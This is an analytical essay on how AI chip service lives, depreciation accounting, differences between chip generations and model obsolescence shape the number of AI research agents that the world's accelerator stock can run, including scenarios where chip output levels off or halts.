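Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026). Better software makes an hour of an old chip's work more valuable without raising its running cost, which gives the owner a reason to keep it. But it may not protect the chip from replacement in a full data centre if the same software improves newer chips just as much. Nadella's argument supports a long service life, but it does not show that six years is a better estimate than five or eight.

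SiliconANGLE describes how a chip might stay in use for six years. It would spend the first two training the largest models, the next two responding to users in real time, and the last two on batch work, where speed matters less. This sequence is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of what owners have done. SiliconANGLE expects the big cloud companies to settle on five-year schedules, as new designs arrive every 12 to 18 months. It discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors.

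AI researchers could use chips even in the last of these stages, because they can do some of their work in batches, such as testing many versions of a program overnight.

Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, argues that the hardware lasts longer than either side estimates. Google Cloud shut down its last machines with P100s on 21 September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Counting from launch overstates a typical chip's service life, as it does with Microsoft's withdrawal dates. At Oak Ridge, only 0.4% of 27,756 V100s had an uncorrectable double-bit memory error in five and a half years, although the chips were busy more than 80% of the time.

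Zeoli still thinks the cloud companies' profits are overstated, because a GPU earns most of its money early while straight-line depreciation spreads its cost evenly. A chip could stay in use for eight years and still warrant faster write-offs in the first three. In that case, Burry would be right that current depreciation is too low, and Nvidia would be right about how long customers use its chips.

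### Reconstructing Meta's fleet

In November 2026, the accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's chip fleet from public data to find out how much an outsider can learn about one company's chips. He published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has said more than its competitors about how many chips it has, and because it does not rent out computing power, which makes its figures easier to interpret.

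Rajgopal separates three questions that people in the dispute tend to mix up: whether Meta spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. None of them can be answered by showing that old chips still work. He also argues that when a company replaces its chips quickly, this does not prove that the old ones have lost their value.

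He compares several ways of valuing a chip. The most relevant to retirement is "value in use", which is what the chip will earn inside the company's own business. He considers this the right basis for deciding whether to keep or replace a chip, but outsiders cannot see it, and it depends on managers' forecasts, which tend to be optimistic. Even managers find it hard to assign income to a single chip, because chips earn money together with software, data and engineers.

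Outside prices are only a partial substitute. The market for used AI chips is small and its prices swing with shortages, so the price on any one day may be misleadingly high or low. A chip that runs Meta's advertising system may also be worth far more to Meta than to any buyer. Companies do not disclose the cost of replacing their old capacity with new hardware, and outside estimates are rough because the new chips may need different buildings, power and cooling.

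Rajgopal also discusses the spending a company needs just to stay where it is, which the investor Warren Buffett defined as what it takes to maintain both sales volume and competitive position. By that definition, a company may have to buy many new chips while all its old ones are still running, which is probably why Brightman's share for replacement is so high.

A company's balance sheet gives a lower limit on how much of its equipment is new. The original cost of Meta's servers and network assets rose from $68.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $98.0 billion a year later, so Meta added at least $29.6 billion of equipment during 2025, or 30% of the final total. If it also removed equipment that had cost $5 billion, it added $34.6 billion, or 35%.

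The same calculation for Amazon gives at least 34%, since its servers and networking equipment rose from $113.2 billion to $172.5 billion. Amazon (2026) notes that its property totals include assets it has already written off completely, so a server with a book value of zero can still appear in the total at its original cost.

These limits are well below the two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity that was less than a year old at the end of 2025. They are based on dollars rather than computing capacity, and newer chips provide more capacity per dollar. The limits also include ordinary servers. Estimating either company's stock of AI researchers would require the number of accelerators of each generation and age still in service, which neither balance sheet gives.

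### Which life belongs in the stock equation

Only service life belongs in the stock equation. In January 2025, Amazon shortened its accounting life for some equipment and Meta lengthened its own. Neither change added or removed a working chip, so neither affected the number of AI researchers the companies could run.

Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early, which did reduce its stock. Cooper reports that Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges for this. The charge reflects the equipment's remaining book value, so the original cost was higher. If the equipment was half written off on average, it had cost about $1.8 billion, or 1.6% of Amazon's servers and networking equipment at the end of 2024. It is unclear from the charge how many of these machines contained accelerators.

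Accounting lives can still help estimate service lives, since a six-year schedule is supposed to be a forecast by people who can see the company's maintenance records and plans. Managers who want to report higher profits have a reason to choose a long life, but Cooper points out that they also have a reason to be realistic, because they must explain the loss if they retire equipment early.

The forecast covers only one owner's use of the chips. If a company sells its accelerators after four years and the buyer runs them for another four, the company can correctly report a four-year life, but a count of the world's AI researchers should be based on an eight-year life.

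Economic life can limit service life in some conditions. If Brightman's calculation left out the purchase price and added the value of using the slot for a newer chip, it would become the shutdown rule, and a loss would mean the owner should retire the chip. The three-year figures would then belong in R. As published, they mostly show that a company may regret buying a chip, which doesn't settle whether it should retire it.

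### Effects through profits and borrowing

Accounting lives and market values can also affect the number of AI researchers by changing how many chips companies buy later. In the stock equation, this effect appears in N, the newly installed chips, rather than in R.

A shorter depreciation schedule lowers a company's reported profits without changing how much cash it has. Kshirsagar writes that Barclays cut its earnings forecasts for AI companies by up to 10% to allow for more realistic depreciation. Investors who rely on reported profits might demand a higher return before providing more money, but those who follow cash flow, as SiliconANGLE recommends, would have no new reason to worry.

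Luria is concerned about Oracle and CoreWeave, which have borrowed heavily. If their equipment needed replacing more often, they would look less profitable and have to pay more for capital. International Business Times' *Companies Are Spending Billions To Build Data Centers* (2026) reports that the capital spending of CoreWeave and the data-centre company Applied Digital far exceeds the cash from their operations, so both need outside money to keep growing at this pace. Luria is not concerned about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have other sources of revenue.

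Some loans also use the chips as collateral. A fall in resale prices can then reduce how much a company can borrow, even if all its chips are running and earning rent.

Lenders' beliefs about chip life could affect how many chips companies can buy mostly through the length of loans. Suppose a company borrows the full $75,000 price of a B200 at 10% interest and repays it in equal yearly amounts over five years. It would pay about $19,800 a year. If the interest rate rose to 13%, it would pay about $21,300 a year, and a fixed yearly budget for repayments would cover 7% fewer chips. If the lender instead kept the rate at 10% but required repayment in three years, the company would pay about $30,200 a year, and the same budget would cover 34% fewer chips than with the original loan.

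When chip output grows 2.5-fold a year, a 10% cut in the latest year's purchases would reduce the stock by about as much as shortening every chip's fixed service life from six years to three. The newest cohort makes up 60% of the stock, so losing a tenth of it would reduce the stock by 6%.

The world's stock would fall by less than that if other companies bought the chips instead. During a shortage, a chip that CoreWeave cannot finance will probably go to Microsoft or Google. The world then has just as many AI researchers, though they work for a different company. Tighter lending has a larger effect when manufacturers cannot sell everything they make, and Nvidia's customers already had unsold servers in late November 2026.

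Kshirsagar's argument implies that long depreciation schedules have increased the stock of chips so far. If these schedules overstate AI companies' profits, the companies can raise money more cheaply and buy more chips. The extra chips run AI researchers now, whether or not their owners recover the cost. Purchases could fall later, when the deferred depreciation lowers reported profits and investors become more cautious.

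Even bankruptcies would not necessarily take installed chips out of use. Kshirsagar compares the AI boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, after which 47 American local telephone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Buyers could get their fibre cheaply and use it for decades. He doubts that three-year-old accelerators would give a new company the same competitive start, because established companies would have better ones. But a buyer who paid very little for the chips would have to cover only their running costs, so many of them could keep running AI researchers.

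## How many researchers each generation of chip can run

A surviving chip's contribution to research depends on how many agents it can run at once. That number differs far more between generations than the chips' H100-equivalent ratings do, so it is better to count AI researchers separately for each generation.

### The stock equation by generation

For each generation, multiply the surviving chips by the agents that one chip can run, add up the results, and then adjust the total for idle time, other uses and productivity:

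L(t) = [C₁(t) × n₁(t) + C₂(t) × n₂(t) + …] × u × a / m

- L is the number of researcher-equivalents, as before.
- Cᵢ is the number of chips of generation i still in service. It comes from deliveries and survival fractions, as for the whole stock.
- nᵢ is the number of agents that one chip of generation i can run at once. If a model is spread over several chips, nᵢ is the number of agents the group runs, divided by the number of chips.
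- u is the share of time that the chips are in use.
- a is the share of the capacity that owners give to running AI researchers.
- m is the number of continuously running agents that match the output of one full-time human researcher.

An agent that does a tenth as much research per hour as a person counts as 0.42 researcher-equivalents, so m is 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4.

In an example with invented numbers, a company has 100,000 older chips that run 2 agents each and 50,000 newer chips that run 30 each, so it can run 1.7 million agents in total. If the chips are in use 60% of the time, a tenth of the capacity goes to research and m is 2.4, the company has about 42,500 researcher-equivalents. The older chips are two-thirds of the company's chips but run only 12% of the agents.

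The simpler formula used earlier, L = S × q × a, does not show this difference because q is an average over all the generations in service. Retiring old chips changes this average as well as the stock.

Even C is hard to measure for some generations. Nvidia's accounts combine the H100 and the H200, which have different amounts of memory, so Epoch AI estimates the switch from one to the other by fitting a curve to six public data points.

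The value of n depends on how fast each agent has to run. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system by MLCommons, the consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 for each request. With five requests, it produced 161 tokens a second for each. A fast agent may finish more work in an hour, so m changes with speed too. An estimate should therefore use values of n and m for the same model running at the same speed.

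There is a similar risk with u. Agents often wait while a computer runs their tests, and the best benchmarks replay those pauses, so n already allows for them. The factor u should then cover only the hours when a chip is broken or has no agents to run.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the agent population

In October 2026, Li and Bye estimated how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could support. Their calculation has four steps:

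1. Project shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory mounted beside an accelerator's processor. Li and Bye start here because the supply of HBM limits how many accelerators manufacturers can make.
2. Convert the memory into GB300-equivalents, meaning the number of GB300s that manufacturers could build with it. The GB300 is a top Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. Each has about 288 GB of memory, so a million terabytes would be enough for about 3.5 million of them.
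3. Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once.
4. Convert the agents into full-time workers by hours alone, at 4.2 workers per agent.

If the chips ran today's best models around the clock, the agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so this is equivalent to about 33 million to 167 million agents. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to serve, there would be about 1.9 billion agents working as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats nearly 2 billion agents as the upper bound because that estimate is based on running cheap models.

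The choice of model therefore changes the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 57 on the same hardware. Doubling the fixed service life of every chip changes the stock by about 6%.

The estimate counts only chips delivered from 2025 onwards and deducts nothing for retirements. For the end of 2027, this gives the same answer as assuming that every chip lasts three years, because only chips from 2025, 2026 and 2027 would then be in service. Including older chips would add little. If capacity additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips from before 2025 will make up about 5% of all the H100-equivalents delivered by the end of 2027, and will run a smaller share of the agents. Delays could matter more, and Li and Bye point out that data-centre construction may hold up some of the hardware.

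They also ask whether anyone would pay for so many agents. The main estimate implies revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the computing capacity serves customers at current prices. Leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually. Serving that demand at current prices would take only about 4–8% of the capacity, although falling prices would raise the share. The rest could train models, run AI researchers or sit idle, so the estimate barely constrains u or a.

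### Why working hours are not research output

Converting Li and Bye's hours to researcher-equivalents requires the remaining factors in the formula. If an agent does a tenth as much research per hour as a person, the chips are in use 60% of the time, and 4% of the capacity goes to research, then the 140 million to 700 million full-time workers become about 340,000 to 1.7 million researcher-equivalents. All three assumptions are illustrative, and an error in any of them changes the answer in proportion.

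Productivity is probably the least certain of the three. Epoch AI's *Publications* page summarises a test from November 2026 in which Kelly Hong gave six leading models real tasks from the organisation's own work. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Using more agents can make up for slowness on tasks they do well, but may not help at all on tasks they do badly, because someone still has to tell the good results from the bad ones. So m could be well below one for writing code and very large for choosing which experiment to run.

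Research output may also grow more slowly than the number of agents. Copies of one model will often try the same ideas. Many AI experiments also need accelerators, and a chip training a test model cannot run agents at the same time.

### Why operations per second overstate old chips

Counting in H100-equivalents assumes that the work a chip can do is proportional to its 8-bit operations per second. This overestimates how much work old chips can do when running agents.

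Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why by modelling the two stages of a request. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel. In the second, called decoding, they produce the output one token at a time. The time for each stage is roughly whichever is longer, the time to do the arithmetic or the time to move the data:

t = max(t_compute, t_bandwidth)

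Epoch AI applies this to Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200s, another Blackwell chip. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 GB. During decoding, the chips must read the whole model from memory for each new token, plus every user's stored context (the KV cache). The rack reads 576 TB a second, so reading the model alone takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

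Suppose 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Prefill takes about a tenth of a second and depends on arithmetic speed. Decoding takes about nine-tenths of a second and depends on memory speed. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory speed would shorten only the prefill.

Chips can serve many users with each read of the model from memory, but each user's context takes up memory too. The model itself takes up a fixed amount, so the room left for contexts grows proportionally faster than total memory. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which leaves 140 GB for contexts after Kimi K2.6 is loaded. Eight GB300s have about 2,300 GB, which leaves 1,800 GB. The GB300s have 3.6 times as much memory but about 13 times as much room for contexts.

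Measurements of two Blackwell chips show the same effect. *AgentX*, a SemiAnalysis article (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), reports that eight B300s running DeepSeek V4 Pro had room for about 43 million tokens of context, compared with 22 million for eight B200s. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the model's roughly 1.6 trillion parameters would take up about 800 GB on either set of chips at half a byte each, and the remaining memory is roughly twice as large on the B300s.

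Links between chips matter because large models are spread over many chips, which must exchange results for each token. The GB300 comes in groups of 72 with fast links, while the B300 comes in servers of eight. Nexithon Technologies reports that in Epoch AI's model, the GB300 has about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the B300, even though the silicon is the same.

The number format also affects how many researchers a chip can run. Blackwell chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 8-bit numbers and half the time to move. An H100 can save memory by storing a model in 4-bit form, but it has to convert the numbers to a larger format before using them, so its arithmetic is no faster.

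The table compares an H100 with a GB300 on each measure. No single specification shows more than a ninefold gap, but the advantages compound.

| Measure | H100 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 5 quadrillion | 2.5 |
| Operations per second in the fastest format | 2 quadrillion (8-bit) | 15 quadrillion (4-bit) | 7.5 |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4 |
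| Memory size | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6 |
| Chips in a group with fast links | 8 | 72 | 9 |
| Estimated capacity to run agents | – | – | about 25 |

The relative importance of these measures depends on the work. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the amount of computation an agent needs per unit of memory size or speed varies substantially with the task (chatting or operating a computer, for example) and the design of the model. A fixed weight for an old chip therefore cannot be right for every kind of AI researcher.

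### The Inference Performance Index

The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index in November. It models how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agentic workloads that Li models.

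On this scale, a million H100s amount to about 40,000 GB300s. Converting by 8-bit operations would give 400,000, and converting by memory size would give about 280,000. The memory-based figure is a reason to think Li and Bye's estimate of the agent population is slightly too high, because some of the memory shipped in 2025 went into Hopper chips, which run far fewer agents per gigabyte than a GB300.

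Li's follow-up, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with data on chip sales. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the number of agents per H100e rose by a factor of about 1.8. Most of this increase should reflect the growing share of new chips in the stock, since the calculation is based on which chips companies bought.

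Epoch AI's May estimate put growth in inference capacity lower, at 3.4-fold a year, in line with its estimate for computing capacity. Memory speed was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year. The May model covered only Blackwell racks and dealt mainly with arithmetic and memory speed. The November index is the better guide for agents because it also compares older chips and includes the links between chips.

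Faster growth makes service life matter even less. If the number of agents grew 4.6-fold every year, keeping every chip for six years instead of three would add about 1% (4.6^(−3)) to the total, compared with 6% at 2.5-fold growth.

But growth of 4.6-fold may not last, because it includes the move from Hopper servers to large Blackwell racks. The gain from the next generation is uncertain. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a Vera Rubin system with 72 chips was 95% faster than the GB300, while Nvidia advertises an advantage of up to 30-fold per megawatt when each user receives 160 tokens a second. Both figures could be accurate, since the newer system's lead may be much larger at high speeds, but most AI researchers would not need to run at the speed where that lead is largest.

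### What AgentX measured

The index is a model, so it should be compared with measurements. SemiAnalysis built its AgentX benchmark from 393 sessions of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the published records omit the prompts and code but keep the length and timing of each request, the context it shares with earlier ones, and the points at which the agent started subagents. The benchmark replays these sessions with different numbers of simultaneous users.

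For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. The chips' memory limits how much of the stored work from earlier turns they can reuse. Eight B300s serving 384 sessions at once had 91% of the required context in their own memory. Eight B200s serving about half as many sessions had only 73%, and fetched much of the rest from the server's slower main memory.

The clearest comparison with an H100 is for Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 using 4-bit numbers delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. A B300 costs more, so the ratio per chip must be higher. If it costs twice as much per hour, in line with the September rents for B200s and H100s, one B300 does the work of about 24 H100s.

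Epoch AI's index implies a lower figure for the B300 of about 13, which is the GB300's 25 divided by its 1.9-fold advantage over the B300. The two results differ by nearly a factor of two, which is unsurprising given the different models and speeds. Both are far above the 2.5 that H100-equivalents would give.

Older chips compared better with newer ones under light loads. The H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar when serving DeepSeek V4 Pro to few users. It fell behind at high throughput because it ran out of memory, and moving contexts to the server's main memory caused unreasonable delays.

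Large racks did not always deliver more per dollar either. For the model MiniMax M3, eight-chip servers with B200s or B300s did better than the GB200 and GB300 racks. Quilici and colleagues say this was partly because nobody had yet written well-tuned code for spreading that model over many chips. The advantage of linking 72 chips is therefore less dependable than the index's single figure of 1.9 suggests.

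### Retiring the older half of a fleet

Suppose a company has a million H100s and a million GB300s, and retires every H100. Its stock falls from 3.5 million H100-equivalents to 2.5 million, a loss of 29%. By the index's ratio, a GB300 can run 25 times as many agents as an H100, so the number of agents the company can run falls by only 1/26, or 4%. If u, a and m are the same for both generations, they cancel out, and the company also loses 4% of its AI researchers.

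An analyst who assumed that the number of researchers fell in proportion to H100-equivalents would overstate the loss about sevenfold. The company would need 40,000 more GB300s to replace the lost agents, but 400,000 to replace the lost H100-equivalents.

The loss depends on the ratio between new and old chips. If the newer half were B300s in eight-chip servers, each running 13 times as many researchers as an H100, the loss would be 7%. It would be larger still for small models, because they leave an old chip with plenty of spare memory. The Institute for Progress estimates rough parity per dollar on many inference tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a 25-fold gap except for long sessions with large models.

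The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for the wider stock of chips. Jensen Huang's late-2025 count of shipments included 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells. If every Hopper is treated as an H100 and every Blackwell as a GB300, the Hoppers made up 35% of the H100-equivalents but could run only 5% of the agents. The true share of agents was probably higher, because many of the Hoppers were H200s with more memory and many of the Blackwells were less capable than a GB300. Even so, retiring all the Hoppers would have reduced the number of possible AI researchers by a much smaller percentage than it reduced computing capacity.

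### Progress in hardware and progress in software

The number of agents per chip can be split into two parts:

nᵢ(t) = hᵢ × zᵢ(t)

The factor hᵢ depends on the hardware and is fixed once the chip is made, while zᵢ depends on software and can rise throughout the chip's life. Better software can therefore raise the number of AI researchers overnight on chips that are already running, but better hardware raises it only when owners install new chips.

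The gains from software can be large. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's software improved its MLPerf results by up to 1.6 times between two rounds of the benchmark. In speculative decoding, an older technique, a small draft model proposes several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass, so the chips read the main model from memory less often. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

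Better scheduling also helps. Nexithon Technologies describes TaiChi, a system that changes how chips divide their time between prefill and decoding. It served up to 40% more requests within set time limits than the best existing methods.

Some improvements come from the equipment around the chip. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius tested eight B300s with 512 coding sessions for eight hours. Adding shared flash storage for old context raised the output per chip 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. WEKA has an interest in showing that storage helps. The baseline also kept context only in the chips' own memory, so the gain would be smaller for an owner who already used the server's main memory.

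SemiAnalysis notes that software releases that improve performance can be days apart, so a benchmark run only once is soon out of date. Any published value of n will therefore tend to be too low for a chip that stays in service for several more years.

If software doubled the output of every chip, the mixed fleet of H100s and GB300s would run twice as many agents, and retiring the H100s would still remove 4% of them. If software doubled the output of only the GB300s, retiring the H100s would remove 2%. The second case is often more realistic, because engineers put most of their effort into new hardware. Quilici and colleagues say that neither Nvidia nor the maintainers of vLLM, a program for serving models, have focused on making Kimi K3 run well on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Hoppers would need specially written code to serve that model quickly. Even with good code,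 techniques that depend on 4-bit arithmetic will never speed up an H100 as much as a B300.

### Model versions age faster than chips

The model running on a chip can become obsolete long before the chip does. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly this happens, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models from nearly every major company. It tracks each model version's share of total revenue from its fourth week on sale.

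A typical frontier version's share halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% in a year. Newer versions from other companies took about four-fifths of what it lost. Developers usually announced a version's retirement after eleven months, when it had about a fortieth of its peak share, and stopped serving it after sixteen months.

All of this is obsolescence, because a model's parameters do not wear out. A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only slightly less than before.

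OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, so these rates are probably faster than in the market as a whole. Large companies that have tested a particular version in their own systems switch more slowly. But an AI company choosing a model for its own research has little reason to wait, and may start using a new version before customers can.

When a new version of a model replaces an old one, the same chip can run it. If each version lasts sixteen months, a chip that stays in service for six years could run four or five in succession. Zhang and colleagues treat models and hardware as separate assets with different lives, and conclude that it makes no sense to spread the cost of developing a model over the life of the chips that trained it. Treating chips as if they aged as fast as models would be just as serious a mistake in a count of AI researchers. Applying the 96%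 decline to the stock of accelerators would remove almost every chip more than a year old, even though those chips are running newer and more capable models.

A new model version changes both n and m. If the new model is twice as large, each chip may run half as many agents. If each agent also does three times as much research, the chip's contribution rises by half. An old chip can therefore contribute more research than before while its share of the world's agents shrinks.

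Memory is the limiting factor. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 GB at half a byte each. Five GB300s could hold them, but it would take at least 18 H100s. Those would be spread across three servers, and the links between servers are much slower than the links inside them. Quilici and colleagues found that Kimi K3 did not fit on a single B200 server and that Hopper chips struggled to run it. They consider it similar in size to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, so the problem affects the kind of model companies would most want to use for research.

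Nvidia's own figures show that the advantage of newer chips depends heavily on the size of the model. Nvidia advertises that a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3. These are best cases that Nvidia chose, and part of the difference between them comes from the lack of Kimi K3 software for Hopper chips such as the H200. But both comparisons use the same chips, so the change of model and software alone cut the H200's relative output about fivefold.

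An H100 in this position still counts as one H100e and may still earn a good rent, but its n for research with the largest models has fallen close to zero. Lowering n here is correct and does not count obsolescence twice, because the chip runs fewer agents of these models. The number of researchers lost then depends on whether the work can be divided. If smaller models can do part of the research, such as running tests or searching through code, a company can give those tasks to its H100s and keep the GB300s for the agents that need the largest model.

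## What happens to growth when chip output slows

Service life has had little effect on the number of AI researchers so far because chip output has grown so quickly. If output levelled off, service life would determine how long the stock of chips kept growing and how large it became.

### The growth identity

Dividing each term of the stock equation by the stock at the start of the year gives the stock's growth rate:

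growth rate = N / S − R / S

The growth rate is new output divided by the stock, minus the retirement rate. This is an identity, like the stock equation, so it holds for any pattern of retirements.

If chip output grows 2.5-fold a year and chips last three years, each year's new chips equal 160% of the existing stock, and 10% of the stock retires. If chips never retired, those figures would be 150% and zero. The stock grows by 150% a year in both cases, because a shorter chip life raises both figures by the same number of percentage points as long as output grows steadily.

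With a fixed life of L years, the chips that retire now are the ones that arrived L years ago. If output multiplies by G each year, replacing them takes this share of current output:

G^(−L)

When G is 2.5, replacement takes 6.4% of output with a three-year life and 0.4% with a six-year life. When G is 1.2, it takes 58% with a three-year life and 33% with a six-year life. If output doesn't grow, replacement eventually takes all of it. A slowdown therefore reduces the stock's growth in two ways, because fewer new chips arrive than would have otherwise and a larger share of them only replace retired ones.

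Replacing retired chips here means replacing their capacity. Four B200s have the capacity of ten H100s, so the number of chips in service can fall while the stock measured in H100-equivalents stays the same.

### Output that levels off

Suppose output grows 2.5-fold a year and then stays flat at I units a year. By the steady-growth formula, the stock when growth stops is 1.02I if chips last three years and 1.09I if they last six.

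Over the next year, manufacturers deliver another I units. Owners who keep chips for three years retire those that arrived between two and three years before output levelled off. These amount to only 0.10I because output was much lower then. Owners who keep chips for six years retire less than 0.01I. The stock is now 1.92I with three-year lives and 2.08I with six-year lives.

| Years after output levels off | Stock, three-year life | Growth over the year | Stock, six-year life | Growth over the year |
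|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02I | – | 1.09I | – |
| 1 | 1.92I | 88% | 2.08I | 91% |
| 2 | 2.65I | 39% | 3.06I | 47% |
| 3 | 3.00I | 13% | 4.02I | 31% |
| 4 | 3.00I | 0% | 4.92I | 22% |
| 5 | 3.00I | 0% | 5.65I | 15% |
| 6 | 3.00I | 0% | 6.00I | 6% |
| 7 | 3.00I | 0% | 6.00I | 0% |

When chip output stops rising, growth in the stock falls from 150% to about 90% in the first year, whether chips last three years or six. After that, service life determines when growth stops and how large the stock becomes. The three-year stock stops growing after three years, while the six-year stock keeps growing until it is twice as large as the three-year stock.

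If chip output grew 2.5-fold from its 2025 level, it would be about 33 million H100e in 2026. If output then stayed at that level, the stock would level off at about 100 million H100e if chips last three years, or about 200 million if they last six.

The chip stock always settles at yearly output (I) multiplied by the average service life, and the survival pattern affects only how the stock gets there. With a constant loss rate and an average life of three years, the stock would start at 0.80I, reach 2.19I after three years and 2.70I after six, and keep approaching 3I.

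Once output slows, owners may also change how long they keep chips. Suppose they have been retiring chips at three years and switch to six when output levels off. No chip then reaches retirement age for three years, after which the stock is 4.02I, the same as if owners had always kept chips for six years. The final level therefore depends on how long owners choose to keep chips after the slowdown.

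Chips would probably stay in use longer than they do today. Under the shutdown rule, one reason owners remove a working chip is that a newer one could earn more in its slot, and they would do this less often if few new chips were available. If output slowed because demand was weak, rents would also fall, but they would have to fall very far before owners with spare slots switched their chips off.

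### The delayed effect of a surge

When chips have a fixed life, a surge in deliveries leads to a surge in retirements years later. Suppose output reaches 33 million H100e in 2026, then falls to 20 million a year and stays there. With a three-year life and the cohort sizes from Epoch AI's sales data, the stock would grow to 73 million by the end of 2028. In 2029, owners would retire the 33 million from 2026 and install only 20 million. The stock would shrink by 18%, to 60 million, even though manufacturers delivered as many chips as in 2028.

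With a six-year life, the same thing would happen three years later and more mildly. The stock would reach 133 million by the end of 2031 and fall by 10% in 2032.

This effect is small when output grows rapidly. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year after 2026, it would exceed 500 million H100e in 2029, and replacing the 2026 chips would take only 6% of that.

The size of the drop also depends on how close together the chips retire. If half of each cohort retired at two years and half at four, the stock would peak at about 67 million in 2029 and fall by 10% in 2030. If chips were lost at a constant rate, with an average life of three years, the stock would rise slowly from about 49 million at the end of 2028 towards 60 million, without ever falling.

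A constant retirement rate removes the delay because chips retire at the same rate whatever their age. *Implications of Geometric Cohort Depreciation*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, notes that if every cohort depreciates at the same constant rate, so does the whole stock. A forecaster who uses a constant rate will therefore never predict a wave of retirements, even if many companies bought their chips in the same two years and plan to replace them on the same schedule.

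### A halt in output

Output could also stop almost completely. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC controls essentially all the capacity for CoWoS, the advanced packaging that joins an accelerator's processor to its memory. A war or a natural disaster could close TSMC's packaging factories. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers package a chip roughly eight weeks before it ships, so deliveries would almost stop about two months after a closure.

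The table shows how much of the stock would remain if output had been growing 2.5-fold a year until the halt. The last column assumes that owners keep every working chip and lose 1% a year to physical failure, which is roughly what the replacements on the Delta system suggest for chips in constant use.

| Years after the halt | Three-year life | Six-year life | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99% |
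| 2 | 64% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% | 97% |
| 4 | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 95% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 94% |

Both fleets with fixed lives shrink slowly at first and then quickly, because most of their chips arrived shortly before the halt. The three-year fleet loses half its capacity after 2.3 years and the six-year fleet after 5.2 years. If output had been flat for a long time before the halt, the chips' ages would be evenly spread, so the three-year fleet would lose a third of its original capacity each year and the six-year fleet a sixth.

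The last column is the most realistic for the first few years. Owners have no reason to unplug a working chip when nothing can replace it, and a shortage would raise the value of its work. The column is less certain for later years, because Blackwell chips are still new. If a hardware fault raised permanent failures to 9% a year, 58% of the chips would remain after six years.

A halt in chip output would therefore stop the number of AI researchers from growing long before it reduced that number by much. In the meantime, better software could still increase the number of researchers that the remaining chips could run.

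### What a constant stock of chips means for research

The growth rate of the number of AI researchers is roughly the sum of the growth rates of the chip stock, the number of researchers per H100e, and the share of the stock that goes to research. If chip output stays constant, the stock eventually stops growing, and any further growth in the number of researchers must come from the other two factors.

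The research share can rise only until it reaches 100%, which would be a one-time, 25-fold increase from 4%. Companies would probably stop well before then, because running more AI researchers would leave too few chips for the experiments those researchers need. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading AI company will use only 6% of its computing capacity to run AI researchers during 2027, and up to 35% for experiments.

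One company can also keep growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips. AI 2027 projected that the leading company's capacity would grow 40-fold by the end of 2027, tenfold from growth in the world's stock and fourfold from a larger share of it. A company could still achieve the fourfold increase if world output stalled, but other companies would then have fewer chips for their own AI researchers.

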